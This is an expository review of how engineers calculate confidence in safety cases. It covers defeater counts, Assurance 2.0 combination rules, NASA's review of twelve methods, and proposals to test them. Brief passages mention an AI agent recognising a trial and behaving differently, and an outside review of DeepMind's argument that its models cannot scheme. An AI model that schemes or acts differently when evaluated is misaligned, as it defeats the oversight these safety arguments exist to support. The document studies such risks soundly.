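Splitting a defeater can raise the score without new evidence. Suppose there are two defeaters, that the pump might overdose a patient and that the cut-off might miss an air bubble, and the engineers have eliminated only the first. The score is 1|2. If they list overdosing separately for each of ten flow rates, the score becomes 10|11, and the average in Duan's scheme rises from 50% to 91%.

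Goodenough and colleagues found a milder case themselves. Their program has two paths through its four blocks, so the successful test scores 3|4 if the engineers count blocks and 1|2 if they count paths. They concluded that people cannot compare such scores directly, but noted that one doubt remains either way. In later work they advise readers to look at the number of remaining defeaters rather than the proportion eliminated. This helps when engineers split a defeater they have already dealt with. But if they split the air-bubble defeater into ten, the number remaining goes from one to ten, again with no change in the pump or the evidence.

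Graydon imagines engineers who support a claim about software with test results. One defeater is that they tested the wrong version. Another, trivial one is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was writing it. A team that has eliminated only the first has a good case, and a team that has eliminated only the second has almost none, but both score 1|2. If the second team thinks of eight other far-fetched defeaters and eliminates those too, it scores 9|10.

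Cohen's ordering would prevent this. If the first test covers the version and the second covers both the version and the memory errors, the first team gets 1|2 and the second team gets 0|2.

In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues accepted that a score should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, and planned further work on this. They later decided that it was not essential, because developers would leave out low-impact defeaters just as they leave out negligible hazards. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently. Deciding which defeaters to leave out also requires judging their importance, which the count was supposed to avoid.

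Cohen had considered counting tests and rejected it for similar reasons. Whether a bird is mating probably matters more to a hypothesis about its plumage than the temperature does, so passing one test can support a hypothesis more than passing another. The step from 1|n to 2|n need not equal the step from 3|n to 4|n, so adding or multiplying the grades makes no sense. There is also no reason to think that a grade of 3|5 for a hypothesis about plumage represents as much support as 3|5 for one about a drug's toxicity, since the tests are different. Only the two ends of the scale, passing no tests and passing all of them, mean the same in every field.

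Graydon allows that defeaters might still be similar enough in practice for a count to work reasonably well, but found no published study that had tested this.

### The count as a record

Goodenough and colleagues want reviewers to look at the remaining defeaters and decide which ones deserve more work. They say that i|n "is not a fraction", and the best argument for the notation is that it was never meant to show how likely a claim is to be true.

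If each of the four blocks in their program has a one in 1,000 chance of containing the kind of error in question, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of such errors before anyone runs it. After a successful test of three blocks, the figure is 99.9%. An assessor told only "99.6%" would not know that nobody had tested anything. The Baconian probability goes from 0|4 to 3|4, which shows how much the test accomplished and that one block has still not run.

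Schum also values Cohen's approach because it draws attention to how many relevant questions remain unanswered. Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, connect the approach to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who described the weight of evidence as the balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. They accept that arithmetic cannot be done on the grades and that comparing them is usually meaningless, but they would still report a grade alongside other measures of confidence to indicate how complete the evidence is.

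This is a reasonable use, but most of the benefit comes from the list of defeaters and very little from the two numbers. For a reviewer who reads "3|4, block 3 not tested", the important part is "block 3 not tested". BlackBerry QNX describes its use of the method as "still not quantitative", and thinks it makes the safety case more honest. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon also proposed that engineers list the gaps in their knowledge and argue that each remaining gap is acceptable, without calculating a score.

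Graydon does not rule out a use for the count. Its supporters would have to identify a benefit, show that using the count delivers it, and show that the benefit outweighs the harm done when a weaker argument gets a higher score. In 2016, Graydon knew of no published study on either of the last two points. Graydon recommended that researchers give the count a different name from Cohen's ranks and tell readers plainly that nobody has yet established its validity.

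## Simple rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, keeps the defeaters but doesn't count them. Engineers first resolve the defeaters, then judge whether the argument is logically sound, and only then calculate confidence with a few rules from elementary probability.

### What happens before the calculation

Once engineers have resolved the defeaters, the only ones still standing are those they have accepted as residual doubts. (Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes put the check for soundness before this step, but the calculation always comes last.)

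An argument is sound if its evidence is good enough and every step is deductive, meaning that the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them (the parent claim). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require deductive steps because a step that only makes the parent claim likely must be either wrong or missing a subclaim, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. Their software can check that every branch of the argument ends in evidence or an assumption, but human reviewers have to decide whether the steps are deductive, because the claims are written in ordinary language.

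Reviewers also have to separate what the evidence measured from what it is supposed to show. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The engine needed the armour, even though it had fewer holes per square foot. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the sample contained only aircraft that had survived, and most aircraft hit in the engine had not come back.

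An assessor can also be very confident in a claim after seeing evidence that added nothing to that confidence. In the earlier example of the pump's bench trial, an assessor who was already 90% sure that the cut-off worked became 97.7% sure after it passed. If faulty cut-offs passed the trial as often as working ones, the assessor would still be 90% sure afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the original trial, a working cut-off was 4.75 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (95% ÷ 20%). Once the evidence has passed this check, they use the assessor's confidence in the claim, given the evidence, as the starting number.

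Assessors then calculate confidence one step at a time, working up the argument. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that tests covered the whole program, and 95% sure that full coverage would rule out unreachable code (leftover code that should never run but might after a fault). The assessor is also 90% sure of the side-claim that the engineers measured coverage on the program as it will actually run. Confidence that there is no unreachable code is then 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 68.4%.

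### When every subclaim has to be true

When a step in the argument has several subclaims, an assessor needs a rule for combining the confidence in each. Suppose the assessor has confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three subclaims, so the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

If the parent claim needs all three subclaims, the argument for it fails when at least one is false. The probability of this is at most the sum of the three doubts, 0.45, so confidence that all three are true is at least 0.55. This is the *sum of doubts* rule. It needs no assumption about how the subclaims are related, but it is pessimistic because it counts twice any case in which two subclaims are false. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the rule gives a confidence of zero.

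If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all three are true is the *product of confidences*, 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612.

Subclaims often depend on one another. For the pump's cut-off to work, the detector has to notice the bubble, the controller has to react to the detector, and the valve has to close on the controller's command. The assessor can then use a *chain of conditional probabilities*, multiplying confidence in the first subclaim by confidence in the second if the first is true, and by confidence in the third if the first two are true. The result is exact if the inputs are right. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, confidence in the first subclaim is 0.9 and the conditional figures are 0.89 and 0.95, so overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.

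In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby argued that the plain product is usually equivalent, because someone judging one part of a sound argument assumes the rest of it holds. Some assessors may think this way, but you can't tell from their figures, so whoever collects the figures has to ask them.

The probability that all three subclaims are true cannot be higher than 0.8, the confidence in the weakest one, no matter how the subclaims are related.

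### When each subclaim supports the whole claim

Engineers might look for unreachable code by testing the program and also by static analysis, in which software examines the code without running it. Either method could justify the parent claim by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area, of which each method covers a part. Confidence is the total area covered:

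confidence in the claim = confidence from testing + confidence from analysis − overlap

If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, testing leaves 5% doubt. If the methods are independent, static analysis removes 90% of that doubt, which leaves 0.5%. This calculation, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, is the *product of doubts*, and it gives a combined confidence of 99.5%.

If static analysis can find only problems that testing would find anyway, it adds nothing, and confidence stays at 95%. The rule for this complete overlap is to take the *maximum*, which is also the safe choice when nobody knows how much the methods overlap. The assumption about overlap matters most when confidence is low. Two methods that each give 49% could together give anything from 49% to 98%, and the product of doubts gives 74%.

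Littlewood and Wright's network shows how wrong the independence assumption can be. In the case with positively related weaknesses, the separate legs left doubts of 12% and 7.4%, and the two together left 6.2%. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.9%, while the maximum rule gives 7.4%, which is much closer.

The rule can be too optimistic even when the two methods are independent, because both figures may include the same initial confidence. Suppose the assessor was 80% sure before seeing any evidence, that testing alone would raise this to 95%, and that static analysis alone would raise it to 90%. The assessor's initial odds were 4 to 1. Testing alone multiplies these odds by 4.75, to 19 to 1, and static analysis alone multiplies them by 2.25, to 9 to 1. Together they give 4 × 4.75 × 2.25 = 42.75 to 1, which is 97.7%. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% given by multiplying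 the doubts. The two calculations roughly agree only if the assessor started near 50%.

Philosophers have long held that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence. Claveau and Grenier show that this principle fails in more circumstances than earlier work had suggested, and conclude that it is at best a rule of thumb with many exceptions.

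Bloomfield and Rushby handle doubts about independence with a side-claim that testing and static analysis are different enough. If the assessor is 90% sure of this claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. They conclude that a second method adds little if its independence is doubtful. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so by this calculation adding static analysis reduces confidence. The assessor still has the test results if the side-claim is false, and allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

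### When subclaims cover separate parts

Engineers often divide an argument by hazard, component or operating condition. Bloomfield and Rushby then take a *weighted average* of confidence in the parts, weighting each by its share of the total risk. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30% from hazard 2 alone and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

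They derive this from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of several situations occurs. The average could therefore be the probability that the system copes with the next dangerous situation, of whatever kind. A safety case usually makes the stronger claim that *every* hazard is under control. If the 80% is the assessor's confidence that the third part is under control, confidence in the whole claim cannot be higher than 80%, and would be 68.4% if the parts were independent.

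Better weights can correct the effect of splitting hazards but not this problem, because no choice of weights turns an average into the probability that all the parts are under control.

### Seven answers from three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby's report of December 2025 applies every rule to the same three confidences:

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | all subclaims needed, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
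| Product of confidences | all needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | all needed, each depends on those before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Equal average | separate parts with equal risk | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | separate parts with unequal risk | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Maximum | each supports the whole claim, full overlap | largest of the three | 0.9 |
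| Product of doubts | each supports the whole claim, independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

For the weighted average, the report prints the formula shown here but gives the answer as 0.865. The formula gives 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.17 = 0.86. Pairing the weight of 0.3 with 0.85 and the weight of 0.2 with 0.8 gives 0.865, so the report probably has two numbers swapped, which is a harmless error.

The range of answers matters much more. Doubt about the parent claim runs from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150. Some of this variation is legitimate, because 0.9 means different things in different rows. In the first three rows it is confidence in something the parent claim needs, in the averages it is confidence about one part of the risk, and in the last two rows it is confidence in the parent claim from one line of support. An assessor who hasn't decided which of these meanings applies can justify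 almost any answer.

### Why the sum and product rules fell out of favour

Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby used only the sum of doubts and the product of confidences. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* recommended the product for independent subclaims. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they offered both rules, said there was no reason to think either was "correct", and expected any good estimate to lie between the two.

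Both rules give very low figures for large arguments. Suppose each step has three subclaims and a side-claim, all of which need the same kind of support, and the assessor is 99% confident in every item at the bottom:

| Levels of argument | Items at the bottom | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 16 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 64 | 53% | 36% |
| 4 | 256 | 8% | 0% |

The shape of the argument also has no effect under these rules. The product for the top claim includes every number at the bottom, however the engineers arrange the steps in between. Removing evidence therefore raises confidence. If engineers delete the 0.8 subclaim from the example, the product rises from 0.612 to 0.765.

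Bloomfield and Rushby responded in 2024 that engineers can't just delete a subclaim, because the step would no longer be deductive and they would have to repair it. They added that a longer argument can contain stronger steps. Developers of the more critical aircraft software write detailed requirements between the general requirements and the code, which adds a step. If an assessor would be only 80% sure of the direct step but 95% sure of each of the two smaller ones, the longer argument gives higher confidence, at 90%.

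These replies are reasonable, but they leave the final figure too low to use. To predict long-term safety from early experience, Bloomfield and Rushby needed initial confidence above 90%, and they admitted that it might be hard to reach that level with their rules. They expected people to make the final judgement by considering the argument as a whole. In *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA*, a talk about the project that built their software, Rushby (2022) likewise told users not to base overall decisions on the calculated doubt, but said they could use it to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments.

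In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their recommendation of both rules for general use, because neither accounts for why a claim has several subclaims. They still recommend the rules as a supplement, since a rule that is sensitive to one weak subclaim can show where to investigate. The old rules are the safer ones for a claim that requires every hazard to be under control.

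### Does checking soundness first answer NASA's objections?

In many of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples for NASA, an argument has many well-supported subclaims and one very weak one, and the method still returns a high figure. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their own weighted average does the same. They reply that nobody should calculate it for such an argument, because reviewers would not judge the weak subclaim to be true. The argument would then fail the test of soundness, and the engineers would have to fix it first. They attribute the other methods' failures to using one number to show both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is.

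This does deal with the extreme cases, such as the hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete.

It is much less help with moderately weak subclaims. Suppose an argument covers 20 hazards with equal weights, and an assessor is 95% sure that each of 19 is under control and 70% sure about the last. If reviewers accept the last subclaim as true, the average is 93.75%, barely below the 95% it would be if all 20 were equally strong, even though confidence that every hazard is under control cannot be above 70%. If they reject the subclaim, there is no figure. The result therefore depends on a yes-or-no decision about a subclaim that is probably true, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how confident a reviewer has to be to answer yes. They also allow lower thresholds for evidence in less critical systems, so the confidence required may vary from case to case.

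They reply that the calculation helps here by exposing subclaims that are true but only weakly supported. That weakness is visible in the separate figures but not in their average. Reporting the lowest figure next to the average would be a simple remedy.

Some of their own examples would fail the test. In one, an argument about taking a dangerous AI function offline, they calculate an overall confidence of about 22%, with only 48% confidence in one of the three subclaims. A reviewer who thinks a subclaim is more likely false than true can hardly have judged it true. The example is meant to illustrate the arithmetic, but it shows how easily someone can calculate a figure without checking for soundness.

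Nobody has measured how reliably reviewers judge soundness. Bloomfield and Rushby's software treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so a step that reviewers examined and accepted looks the same as one that nobody read. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes qualitative defeaters in general as binary, meaning they either refute a claim or leave it unchanged. If reviewers miss a single defeater, an argument that would have been rejected can therefore get a high score.

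*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme, or secretly work against the people in charge of them. Two reviewers each examined every element in one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The review found an incomplete top claim, badly defined terms, missing side-claims and unresolved defeaters. Measuring how often such a review misses faults would require several teams to judge the same argument separately. Rohlinger and colleagues found near-chance agreement on why defeaters mattered, which is a reason to expect the teams to disagree, although judging soundness is a different task.

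Assessors also choose the combination rule, and the soundness test doesn't check that choice. Bloomfield and Rushby's example about testing software has three subclaims: the specification is correct (99%), the software passed its tests (97%) and the test oracle is correct (92%). They average these and get 96%. But the subclaims are not separate parts of the risk, since a bad oracle undermines the test result. Multiplying them gives 88%, which triples the doubt from 4% to 12%. Bloomfield and Rushby then model the dependencies with the network described earlier, but a busy assessor might stop at the average.

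A team that needs a high figure may be tempted to choose whichever rule produces one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour, and asks engineers to record their reasons whenever they dismiss a defeater. It would also help to record the reasons for choosing a rule, especially if assessors had to do so before they saw the result.

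In the 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that starting with a soundness check eliminates the weaknesses of other methods, "although we need to confirm this claim". By December 2025 they had dropped the qualification, after working through the main types of counterexample on paper. That exercise shows what their rules would do if reviewers judged soundness correctly.

### Four classes of residual doubt

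Reviewers can call an argument sound while it still contains residual doubts, because the method ignores these in the logical assessment. Engineers therefore have to show that ignoring them is safe. For each one, they consider how likely they are to be wrong about it and the worst that could follow, and compare this risk with a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby have four classes:

- *Significant*: the doubt is above the threshold by itself. It doesn't qualify as residual, and engineers have to eliminate or reduce it.
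- *Minor*: one such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- *Manageable*: a group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity engineers have kept below the threshold.
- *Negligible*: even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold, such as a code checker's complaints about style.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain when the case is finished.

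Static analysis illustrates the difference between minor and manageable. The analysis tool sometimes cannot determine whether a piece of code is safe, so a person has to decide and may get it wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such decisions might be acceptable but not 100. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of letting a serious error through, then by the sum of doubts the chance that at least one does so is at most 1% for 10 decisions and 10% for 100.

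The 2022 report uses the same reasoning for the whole argument. A claim can be false even when its argument has been accepted if a step has a gap, if the evidence is misleading, or if a step doesn't apply to this system. Doubt about the claim is therefore at most the sum of all doubts of these three kinds. An assessor can judge residual doubts negligible and leave them out of the confidence calculation, or give each one a number and include it.

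The classes are useful because they make engineers consider how many small doubts they have accepted. But someone still has to set the threshold and estimate the risks, and for now Bloomfield and Rushby leave both to expert review. They acknowledge this is difficult for software, where nobody can say what an undiscovered bug would do. They suggest collecting statistics on how often human reviewers are wrong.

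It is harder still when there are no statistics to collect, as with the earlier doubt that an AI agent might recognise a trial and behave differently in real work. The worst outcome could be serious, and successful trials don't show how likely it is. Engineers would have to class that doubt as significant, and under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules they could not calculate a confidence figure until they had dealt with it.

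## The NASA reviews and the evidence on whether the numbers can be trusted

The counterexamples that Bloomfield and Rushby worked through on paper came from a review by Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center. NASA issued the review in May 2016, and *Safety Science* published a version in 2017. Graydon and Holloway asked whether a calculated confidence figure is a good enough basis for putting a critical system into service. A method could fail by that standard and still help engineers find weak points in an argument.

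### Twelve methods and their worked examples

Graydon and Holloway searched the web and research databases, set up alerts for phrases such as "safety case", and followed references from one paper to the next. They found twelve methods in fifteen papers. Eight are the methods of Denney, Zhao, Hobbs and Lloyd, the SERENE project, Ayoub, Cyra and Górski, Duan, and Guiochet. The other four work as follows:

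- Guo writes the whole safety argument as a Bayesian network.
- Zeng and colleagues rate confidence on a five-point scale and combine the ratings with a modified version of Dempster's rule.
- Yamamoto rates evidence from "strongly unsatisfied" to "strongly satisfied" and takes weighted averages up the argument tree.
- Nair and colleagues ask a fixed set of questions about each kind of evidence and combine the answers by Evidential Reasoning, a relative of Dempster–Shafer theory.

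For each method, Graydon and Holloway recorded the developers' claims and the evidence offered for them. They then tried to reproduce the published worked example. If they succeeded, they changed some inputs and looked for an answer that no sensible assessor would accept. They kept the developers' formulas and weights wherever possible.

None of the developers had stated a formal hypothesis, so the reviewers inferred their claims from how they introduced their work. For eight of the methods, the developers wrote as though the result would help someone decide whether a system was safe enough to use. For five, they suggested that analysts would judge arguments more accurately with the method than without it. Cyra and Górski supported this by appealing to research in experimental psychology, but they cited a paper by a computer scientist. Ayoub and colleagues then made the same statement and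 cited Cyra and Górski.

| Method | Theory | Example reproduced? | Problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denney | Bayesian network | yes | good evidence hides bad |
| Guo | Bayesian network | no example to copy | not tested |
| Hobbs and Lloyd | Bayesian network | yes | example unsuitable for a test |
| SERENE | Bayesian network | yes | specific to the method |
| Zhao | Bayesian network | yes | specific to the method |
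| Ayoub | Dempster–Shafer | yes | good evidence hides bad; depends on how hazards are divided |
| Cyra and Górski | Dempster–Shafer | yes | good evidence hides bad; depends on how hazards are divided |
| Guiochet | Dempster–Shafer | no example to copy | not tested |
| Zeng | Dempster–Shafer | yes | good evidence hides bad |
| Duan | opinion triangle | yes | good evidence hides bad |
| Nair | Evidential Reasoning | yes | specific to the method |
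| Yamamoto | weighted average | yes | good evidence hides bad; depends on how hazards are divided |

Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten of the twelve examples, though often not from the papers alone. They borrowed Cyra and Górski's software because the pair had not published the adjustment they fitted to students' judgements. They recovered Denney's inputs by trial and error and came within 0.9 percentage points of the published results. Their figures for Ayoub's example differ from the published ones, apparently because Ayoub and colleagues had used a number from another version of the case. Diemert and colleagues later said these attempts had "minimal success", which is too harsh.

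Nine methods produced at least one implausible answer. Graydon and Holloway say that in six of them, good evidence for one claim could hide missing or adverse evidence for another. Five is a fairer count, because Cyra and Górski's method does not really belong in this group. When Graydon and Holloway gave it evidence that one hazard was out of control, it correctly reported no confidence in the system. Its fault was giving almost equally low grades to systems with reasonable evidence about every hazard.

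Three methods gave different answers when an analyst divided the same hazards differently. The third is Yamamoto's in the review's text but Zhao's in its summary table. Yamamoto's is more likely, because it uses an equally weighted average, which changes when a hazard is split.

The remaining three had faults of their own. SERENE's pattern separated the frequency of failures from their severity, and in Zhao's an incomplete hazard list barely lowered confidence. Nair's fault was in a questionnaire for judging whether to trust a hazard log, the project's record of its hazards. The questions are whether someone independent checked the log, whether the project has identified the manager responsible, whether there are attendance records for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on staff competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long history of incompetence,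 one of whom writes the log while the other checks it. The truthful answer to all four questions is yes, even the last, because a record of incompetence is information on competence. The method then gives very high confidence in the log. Rewording the last question would fix this example, but similar examples will always be possible with a questionnaire about whether documents exist.

### What the counterexamples establish

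A single counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does. "Nine of twelve" isn't a failure rate, because Graydon and Holloway say that their search was not systematic, and they found nothing usable to test for three of the methods. Rushby (2017) overstated the review's findings when he said in a talk that it showed all the methods can deliver implausible results.

Correcting the arithmetic also weakens one of the published results. Merging 19 hazards into one still lowers the score under Ayoub's method, but no longer makes the argument unacceptable.

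Graydon and Holloway object to the way people have applied probability theory and Dempster–Shafer theory to safety arguments. They do not claim to have refuted the theories themselves. Several developers had defended their methods by citing the underlying mathematics. Nair and colleagues were the most specific, listing four desirable properties of Evidential Reasoning. One is that if every premise has the same grade, the conclusion has that grade too. But very different rules can share these four properties, so the properties do not help anyone choose between those rules. Suppose one premise is certainly "very high" and the other certainly "very low". A rule that takes the weaker premise puts all the belief on "very low", while a rule that averages the belief in each grade puts half on "very low" and half on "very high".

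The review addresses several possible defences. One is that the counterexamples are rare exceptions, but only studies of ordinary use could show that. A supporter might also call the inputs unrealistic, but most of them came from the developers' own examples, so this would cast doubt on those examples too.

Another defence of calculation is that somebody has to judge confidence, and no better method exists. Graydon and Holloway reply that a calculation no more accurate than a judgement in words may be riskier, because readers may trust its precision. A further defence is that calculation is at least systematic. They reply that reviewers can also work through an argument systematically in words, and that a systematic method can still give wrong answers.

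These replies are good reasons not to rely on a number alone, but weaker reasons to prefer the usual alternative, review without numbers, which has not passed the same test. All 19 practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues had used some form of review to gain confidence in a safety case, and one thought people relied on peer review more than they should. A fair trial would compare the accuracy of calculated confidence with that of reviewers who discuss the same argument without numbers.

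### Missing inputs and missing pass marks

Engineers can look up how often a valve or a pressure sensor fails, because some industries have collected the figures for decades. They have no comparable source for how strongly a code review supports the claim that software is correct. Most of the methods therefore rely on expert judgement, and Graydon and Holloway found no substantial evidence in any of the papers that the experts' figures are good enough. These figures can vary widely, as they did when Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts about a single system.

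The Toulouse group tried to supply the missing inputs for railways. The signalling standard EN 50129 requires a safety case and recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level, but doesn't explain how the techniques achieve the safety objectives. In *Modelling confidence in railway safety case* (2018), the researchers drew the missing argument in Goal Structuring Notation and surveyed safety experts to estimate the Dempster–Shafer inputs. They then used the results to write guidance, with a train's wheel-slide protection system as the example. A survey is a sensible way to record what experts believe, but it can't show that they are right, and the standard's recommendations already came from experts' beliefs.

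Most of the methods also lack a pass mark, so an assessor who gets a result of 80% can't tell from the method alone whether that is far too low, barely enough or plenty. Nešić describes using a preset threshold, but someone still has to choose the figure and justify it. Without a pass mark, nobody can check whether a method leads to good decisions. The lack of one also weakens some of the counterexamples, because Graydon and Holloway had to infer a pass mark for Ayoub's method from a remark about one example.

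Another problem is that in three of the methods, those of Ayoub, Duan and Yamamoto, the analyst grades each item of evidence without reference to a claim. But a report on dosing tests may be strong evidence that the infusion pump delivers the right dose and no evidence about its battery. In Denney's method, the analyst does consider whether the evidence fits the context, but this may have little effect on the score. With the weights that Graydon and Holloway reconstructed, context makes up an eighth of the top claim's score, so that score could fall by no more than an eighth even if all the evidence came from a different system.

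### Rushby's report for NASA

NASA also paid for a broader study by Rushby and three engineers at Boeing. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* (Rushby, Xu and colleagues, 2015) discusses how to interpret assurance cases, given that they can't prove their claims, and how to counteract confirmation bias. Rushby published an expanded version of his own chapters the same year. He added material on probability, which his employer SRI funded, and said he was more optimistic about probabilistic methods than the NASA report, which was meant to be even-handed.

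Even in this more favourable version, Rushby reports two objections to calculating confidence in a whole argument. Credible probabilities can be very hard to find for many items of evidence, and the calculation leaves out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. He later used the second objection to explain what Graydon and Holloway had found. That explanation fits the methods that average, but it doesn't account for the flaw in Nair's questionnaire.

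Rushby uses a playing card to show why probability and logic can be hard to combine. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and tells you it is an ace. This is evidence that the card is the ace of hearts, since the probability rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. If the card is the ace of hearts, it must be red. Yet the probability that it is red is still 50%, as it was before you learned it was an ace. Evidence can therefore support a subclaim without supporting what follows from it. In this example the evidence covers only half of the subclaim ("ace", but not "hearts"), and Rushby recommends insisting on evidence for every part.

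He then works out what happens to the top claim when engineers save money by accepting weaker evidence. The example has ten claims at the bottom of the argument, all of which have to be true:

| Confidence in the ten claims | Top claim, by sum of doubts | Top claim, by product |
|---|---|---|
| all 99% | 90% | 90% |
| nine at 99%, one at 50% | 41% | 46% |
| all 95% | 50% | 60% |

Rushby suggests on this basis that it is better to weaken all the evidence a little than one item a lot. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the ten doubts add up to 59% in the second row and only 50% in the third. If confidence in the weak claim were 59%, the sum of doubts would give 50% in both rows, and the product would give 54% in the second row and 60% in the third. Spreading the doubt therefore has a small advantage under the product rule and none under the sum of doubts. Rushby considers these rules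 too crude and pessimistic to measure confidence in the top claim.

He is more hopeful about using confidence to predict how a system will perform in service. Let p be the probability that an aircraft's software has no faults, and q the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of completing n flights without a software failure is then

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If p is 90% and q is one in 10,000, there is a 99% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure and a 90% chance of completing 100,000. The second part of the formula shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not, so the chance of no failure never falls below 90%, even after a billion flights. Test flights and the first months of service provide evidence about the second part while the fleet is small, and that record then supports flying a larger fleet.

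Rushby argues that this is the first scientific explanation of why aircraft software certification works. It explains how certifiers could reasonably expect millions of safe flights after only a few thousand test flights. But they would need a trustworthy value for p, which they don't currently calculate.

### Repeatability, stability and prediction

Graydon and Holloway proposed three ways to find out whether a method measures confidence:

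- *Repeatability*: different analysts apply the method to the same argument and get similar results.
- *Stability*: analysts write different but acceptable arguments for the same system, and the method gives each a similar result.
- *Prediction*: systems with higher assessed confidence go on to have fewer accidents and incidents.

A method has to do more than give repeatable results, because an analyst who reported "medium confidence" for every argument would get perfectly repeatable results without measuring anything.

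The closest thing in the review to a repeatability trial is an experiment by Cyra and Górski. They gave 31 final-year master's students in information technology a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. They then divided the students into three groups of about ten, one for each way of combining support: premises that each cover part of a conclusion, premises that are all necessary, and separate arguments for the same conclusion. Each student received five short arguments with grades for the supporting items and had to grade each conclusion.

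The students graded some conclusions twice. On average, their second answer differed from their first by between 0.62 and 1.03 steps on the grading scale, depending on the kind of argument and on whether they were grading the decision or their confidence in it. Their answers differed from the method's by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps. (These are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large differences.)

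The method therefore matched the students' answers about as well as the students matched their own, and Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging. But Cyra and Górski used the same answers to fit the method's adjustment, and do not mention checking it on held-out data. The students may also grade arguments differently from experienced engineers, and the five arguments may not be typical.

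The comparison has another flaw that makes the method look better than it is. Suppose each answer is a student's settled opinion plus a random error. Two answers from the same student then differ by about 1.4 times as much, on average, as one answer differs from the settled opinion. A perfect forecast of every student's settled opinion would therefore miss by at most 1.03 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.73 steps. The method missed by 1.10 when students graded their confidence in conclusions with partial premises. Some of this gap probably comes from disagreement between students, since one formula can't match ten people who disagree. A repeatability trial ought to measure that disagreement, but the published comparison doesn't separate it out.

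A difference of one step matters. In Cyra and Górski's scheme, "with high confidence tolerable" means a belief of 0.40 before the fitted adjustment, and one more step of confidence raises it to 0.53. The students also graded a single inference with the inputs already supplied. Analysts who also had to choose the inputs, for an argument with hundreds of entries, would have many more opportunities to disagree.

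The review offers only paper exercises on stability, such as splitting and merging hazards. A full trial would need several teams to write arguments for one system from the same documents. This would take a lot of work, since the CERN argument alone took months. It would also need care, because the method should give a team's argument a different result if that team noticed a hazard the others missed. Researchers could avoid both problems by reorganising a finished argument without changing the evidence.

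Prediction is the most important of the three and the hardest to test, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Suppose researchers wanted to check whether claims assessed at 95% are false more often than claims assessed at 99%. By a standard calculation, they would need about 280 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every false claim eventually came to light. The published record is much smaller. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, another NASA report, presents twelve example uses of assurance cases from a range of industries.

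The record would also be skewed, because makers will usually improve or abandon a system that gets a low score. Nearly all the systems in service would therefore have high scores. Even a method that was good at identifying dangerous designs could show little relation between scores and accidents among those systems.

In 2016, Graydon and Holloway knew of only two empirical assessments of any of the twelve methods, the students' experiment and a survey by Nair and colleagues. Neither compared confidence with later accidents. Testing predictions about individual claims might be more practical than testing predictions about whole systems. The CERN argument alone contains 146 claims, and later reviews, bug reports and operating records could show which of them were wrong. If about 90% of the claims to which an assessor gave 90% confidence turned out to be true, there would be some reason to trust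 that assessor's numbers, though less so for claims that only a rare accident could disprove.

### What experts and practitioners expect

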